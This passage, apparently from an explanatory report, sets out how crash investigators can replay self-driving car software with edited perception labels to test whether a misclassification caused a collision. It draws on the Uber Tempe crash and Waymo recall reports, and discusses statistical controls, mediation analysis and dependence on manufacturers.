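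The investigator then traces which components received the label. The software's design documents and message logs may show that it went to the planner, the backup layer, the dashboard or only the log. If the label is only for display, as it can be in an end-to-end planner, the investigator will have to change the planner's internal values instead of the label.

Finally, the investigator replays the crash without changing anything. This takes several replays, because software timing can vary between runs and some planners use random numbers. If the car crashes in nearly every replay, the investigator has a sound baseline. If it rarely crashes, the replay is missing something that mattered at the time, and comparisons based on it could be misleading.

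### Changing the label, then the object

The investigator can now correct the label without changing the sensor data. The correction should be made at the classifier's output, so that both the forecast and the plan can change. It should also apply from the moment the car first detects the object. In Uber's 2018 software, a later correction would have counted as a change of class and erased the pedestrian's motion history.

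The opposite test changes the object but holds the label fixed. The investigator might replace the cyclist in the camera and lidar data with a large plastic bag while forcing the label to stay "cyclist". If the plan changes, the planner is using something about the object besides its label.

The investigator should then repeat both tests with the backup layers switched off, in simulation because doing this on the road is unsafe. For Motional's test car, which stopped for a cyclist, this run would have shown whether the car would have kept driving under the planner alone.

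The investigator also needs matched controls. One is to write the recorded label back through the editing tool, which should change nothing. Another is to change the label of an object that could not have mattered, such as a parked car well behind the ego vehicle. A third is to swap two labels that the software's rules treat identically.

| Test | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Replay unchanged | crash recurs | the replay is a usable baseline |
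| Replay unchanged | crash rarely recurs | the replay is missing something important |
| Change only the label | plan changes | the label has causal use in this scene |
| Change only the label | plan stays the same | the label has no effect here, or something else produces the same plan |
| Change the object, hold the label | plan changes | the planner uses other information about the object |
| Change the object, hold the label | plan stays the same | the differences between these two objects don't matter here, apart from the label |
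| Change the label with backups off | car's behaviour changes only now | a backup was hiding the label's effect |
| Control edit | plan changes just as much | the editing may explain the apparent effect |

### A hundred replays each way

In this invented case, a car travelling at 10 m/s hits a cyclist who has stopped in the road. The log gives the label as "unknown". The car has two ways to stop:

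- If the label is "cyclist", the planner starts braking at 3 m/s² from 20 metres away and stops with 3.3 metres to spare. If the label is "unknown", it drives on.
- The backup layer ignores labels. It brakes at 7 m/s² once avoiding the object would take more than 4 m/s², which at this speed is 12.5 metres away. It stops the car with 5.4 metres to spare.

The investigator runs 100 replays with the recorded label and 100 with the corrected one, then repeats both sets with the backup layer off. A few runs differ from the rest because timing and detection vary slightly.

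| Label | Collisions, backup on | Collisions, backup off |
|---|---|---|
| "unknown", as recorded | 3 of 100 | 92 of 100 |
| "cyclist", corrected | 1 of 100 | 4 of 100 |

With the backup on, correcting the label prevents only two collisions in 100, which could easily be chance. This doesn't show that the wrong label was harmless, because the car did crash and the unchanged replay reproduces that crash only three times in 100. The investigator should therefore look for what was different on the day. If a fault had disabled the backup layer, the right comparison is the column with the backup off, where correcting the label prevents 88 collisions in 100, with a 95 per cent interval of about 81 to 95.

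Lawyers often ask whether harm would have happened "but for" a particular fault. Under this test, the wrong label was necessary for the crash if correcting it, and changing nothing else, would have prevented the crash. If each pair of replays uses the same random settings, at most four of the 92 collisions could still happen with the corrected label, so the correction prevents at least 88 of them, or 96 per cent.

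The wrong label is sufficient to cause a crash under given conditions if introducing it into an otherwise safe run makes the vehicle crash. Here it is nearly always sufficient when the backup is off, but almost never when the backup is on.

The but-for test gives the wrong answer when two mechanisms would each have stopped the car. Suppose the label is correct, the backup works and the car stops. If the investigator changes the label to "unknown", the backup still stops the car. If the investigator switches off the backup, the planner still stops it. The test therefore finds that neither mechanism was responsible for the stop, even though the car nearly always crashes with both disabled. The investigator can avoid this error by switching off one mechanism before testing the other.

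The log can also show which mechanism stopped the car. With the correct label, the planner starts braking at 20 metres, and the car slows enough that the backup never reaches its threshold. The planner therefore stops the car, although the backup would have stopped it if the planner had not braked.

In the actual crash, the label was wrong and the backup was broken, so fixing either would probably have prevented it. Of the 92 collisions in 100 runs, correcting the label prevents 88 and restoring the backup prevents 89. These figures add up to far more than 92, so they can't be read as shares of the blame. The company also can't excuse the wrong label by pointing to the broken backup.

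### How much of the effect passes through the label

Some planners use both the label and other information about an object. Mediation analysis estimates how much of the object's effect passes through the label, which in this role is called a mediator. Suppose another planner brakes as follows when the investigator changes the object and the label separately:

| Object in the sensor data | Label "cyclist" | Label "bag" |
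|---|---|---|
| cyclist | 3.0 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² |
| plastic bag | 2.2 m/s² | 0 |

Replacing a correctly labelled bag with a correctly labelled cyclist adds 3.0 m/s² of braking, the total effect. Replacing the bag with a cyclist but keeping the label "bag" adds 1.0 m/s², the direct effect. Correcting the label to "cyclist" then adds the other 2.0 m/s², the indirect effect. Two thirds of the total effect therefore passes through the label.

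The label's share depends partly on the order of the changes. If the investigator changes the label first, the label adds 2.2 m/s² and the object adds only 0.8, which raises the label's share to 73 per cent. Neither order is more correct, so an investigator should report both figures.

Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, extend this to several concepts at once:

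total effect = direct effect + sum of each concept's indirect effect + interaction.

The last term covers effects that can't be credited to any one concept. The paper uses the method to train CCW-Net, a wrapper similar to the CW-Net tested on Motional's car, and evaluates it on simulated aircraft, a car-racing game and bird photographs.

In CCW-Net, the input has no direct effect on the output, because it can reach the output only through the concepts. But each concept is a list of numbers whose length shows whether the concept is present and whose direction can encode how it appears in the scene. The effect credited to a concept may therefore come partly from information that its name doesn't suggest, much as "car" came to mean "near car" in the braking example. Rountree and colleagues also limit their claims to effects within the wrapper, so their measurements wouldn't show how a cyclist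 on the road affects the car.

Their "necessity" also differs from the legal one, because it requires that concepts absent from a scene have no effect even if someone switches them on. A planner that brakes when a tester adds "cyclist" to an empty road would fail this requirement, although its response is good evidence that it uses the label. An investigator who reads that a concept is "necessary" needs to check which meaning the writer intended.

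### A utility pole with a low damage score

On 21 May 2024, a Waymo car with no passengers hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley. Nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covers 672 vehicles, documents that the software detected the pole and the car still hit it.

According to the report, such a collision could happen when all of these were true:

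1. The pole was within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
2. The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
3. The pole was in the car's intended path.
4. No other object nearby would have made the car steer clear.

The report doesn't define the damage score. The name suggests an estimate of how much harm hitting the object would do, which would let a car drive over leaves but not into a wall. The report also doesn't give the pole's class label. The car could have correctly labelled the object "pole" and still hit it, because its decision depended on the score. An investigator who checked only the class label might have found nothing wrong with perception.

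Waymo updated both the software and the map. If Waymo's four conditions are right, either update alone might have been enough, and a replay with both can't show which one mattered. The investigator would need to run the new software with the old map, and the old software with the new map. Those runs still wouldn't show whether the software update raised the pole's score or changed how the car responds to a low one. To test the score directly, the investigator could raise only the score in the old software, with the old map.

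The fourth condition shows how a fault like this can stay hidden. If a rubbish bin had stood beside the pole, the car might have avoided both, and changing the pole's score would have made no difference. *The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), a commentary on the recall, raises the question of how low scores for utility poles got through peer review, simulation and road testing. The need for four conditions at once is probably part of the answer, but not all of it, since a simple check of the scores given to poles could have found the problem without any collision.

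Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that on faster roads a car might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane, so the detection apparently affected the driving, but not enough. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes cars entering motorway construction zones to giving too much priority to other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the zone. Those two faults need different repairs. Replaying each incident with the label "construction zone" supplied would help separate them, because a car that still drove in would have a fault other than failing to recognise the zone.

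### When the edited label contradicts the sensors

An edited label may not fit the rest of the data. If an investigator relabels a cyclist as a lorry, the planner receives an object labelled "lorry" that is only half a metre wide. If the planner is a neural network, its training data may never have included such a combination, and its response could reflect the contradiction more than the label.

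Plausible edits reduce this problem. If the classifier gave "cyclist" a probability of 0.4 and "unknown" 0.5, for example, the car nearly used the corrected label. In Tempe, the software classified the same woman as "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" within a few seconds, so swapping those labels would not have given the planner anything unusual. The investigator can also adjust values that depend on the label, such as the forecast, but should report these changes separately from the label edit.

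### When the replay leaves the recording behind

As in Uber's re-run, the recorded sensor data stops matching the replay once the simulated car brakes. If the car brakes at 3 m/s², it will be 1.5 metres behind its recorded position after one second and 6 metres behind after two. The simulator must then generate what the sensors would have detected from the new position and predict how other people would have reacted, since a cyclist who hears a car braking may stop or hurry.

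The first changed command is therefore stronger evidence than the final outcome. If the planner commands braking two seconds before the original impact in every corrected replay, and never in the unchanged ones, the label's effect on the plan is clear even if the simulator is poor. The investigator can separately check whether the car would have stopped in time with a simple stopping-distance calculation and by repeating the replay in a different simulator.

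### When only the manufacturer can run the software

Investigators often depend on the company whose car crashed. In Tempe, Uber gave the NTSB a summary of the data and a playback, and later ran the simulation itself. After the San Francisco crash, Cruise was the only source for the claim that its updated software would have kept the car still.

The UN rules may make the recordings easier to obtain. Under guidance described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, investigators should be able to retrieve stored data through an interface that meets a publicly available standard. This would not give them the software needed to replay the data.

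NHTSA can demand answers to specific questions, and companies that fail to respond fully or truthfully to its crash-reporting order face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day. In 2026 the agency declined to require independent verification of crash reports, partly because verification would delay them. That reason makes sense for a report due in five days, but it is weaker for a full investigation, where there is time to check a replay.

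If a company won't hand over its software, the investigator can still choose the tests. The investigator could include some edits that should have no effect, without telling the company which ones they are. The investigator could also set the number of replays beforehand and require the results of every run, so that the company can't report only the favourable ones. An outside engineer could watch the runs and confirm the software version. These measures would make manipulation harder but wouldn't rule it out.

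### When newer software writes the label

Companies routinely reprocess old recordings with newer software to find out whether an update works, but the resulting labels are not the ones the car used. In Uber's re-run, for example, the newer software labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, which the software in the car never did. Someone who found that label in a file without the software's version number could conclude that the car had recognised her and failed to respond.

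Every label in a crash file should therefore include the version of the software that produced it. If the version is uncertain, the investigator can run the original software on the original sensor data and compare the results with the log. A few differences might come from timing, but if the logged labels are consistently better, they probably came from a later version.

An investigator can run this check on the label only if the company has kept the software and map the car was using when it crashed. Waymo began installing new software eight days after the car hit the utility pole, and by 6 June, 16 days after the crash, every affected vehicle had both the new software and the new map. That was the right thing to do for safety, but it left no car on the road running the old combination.
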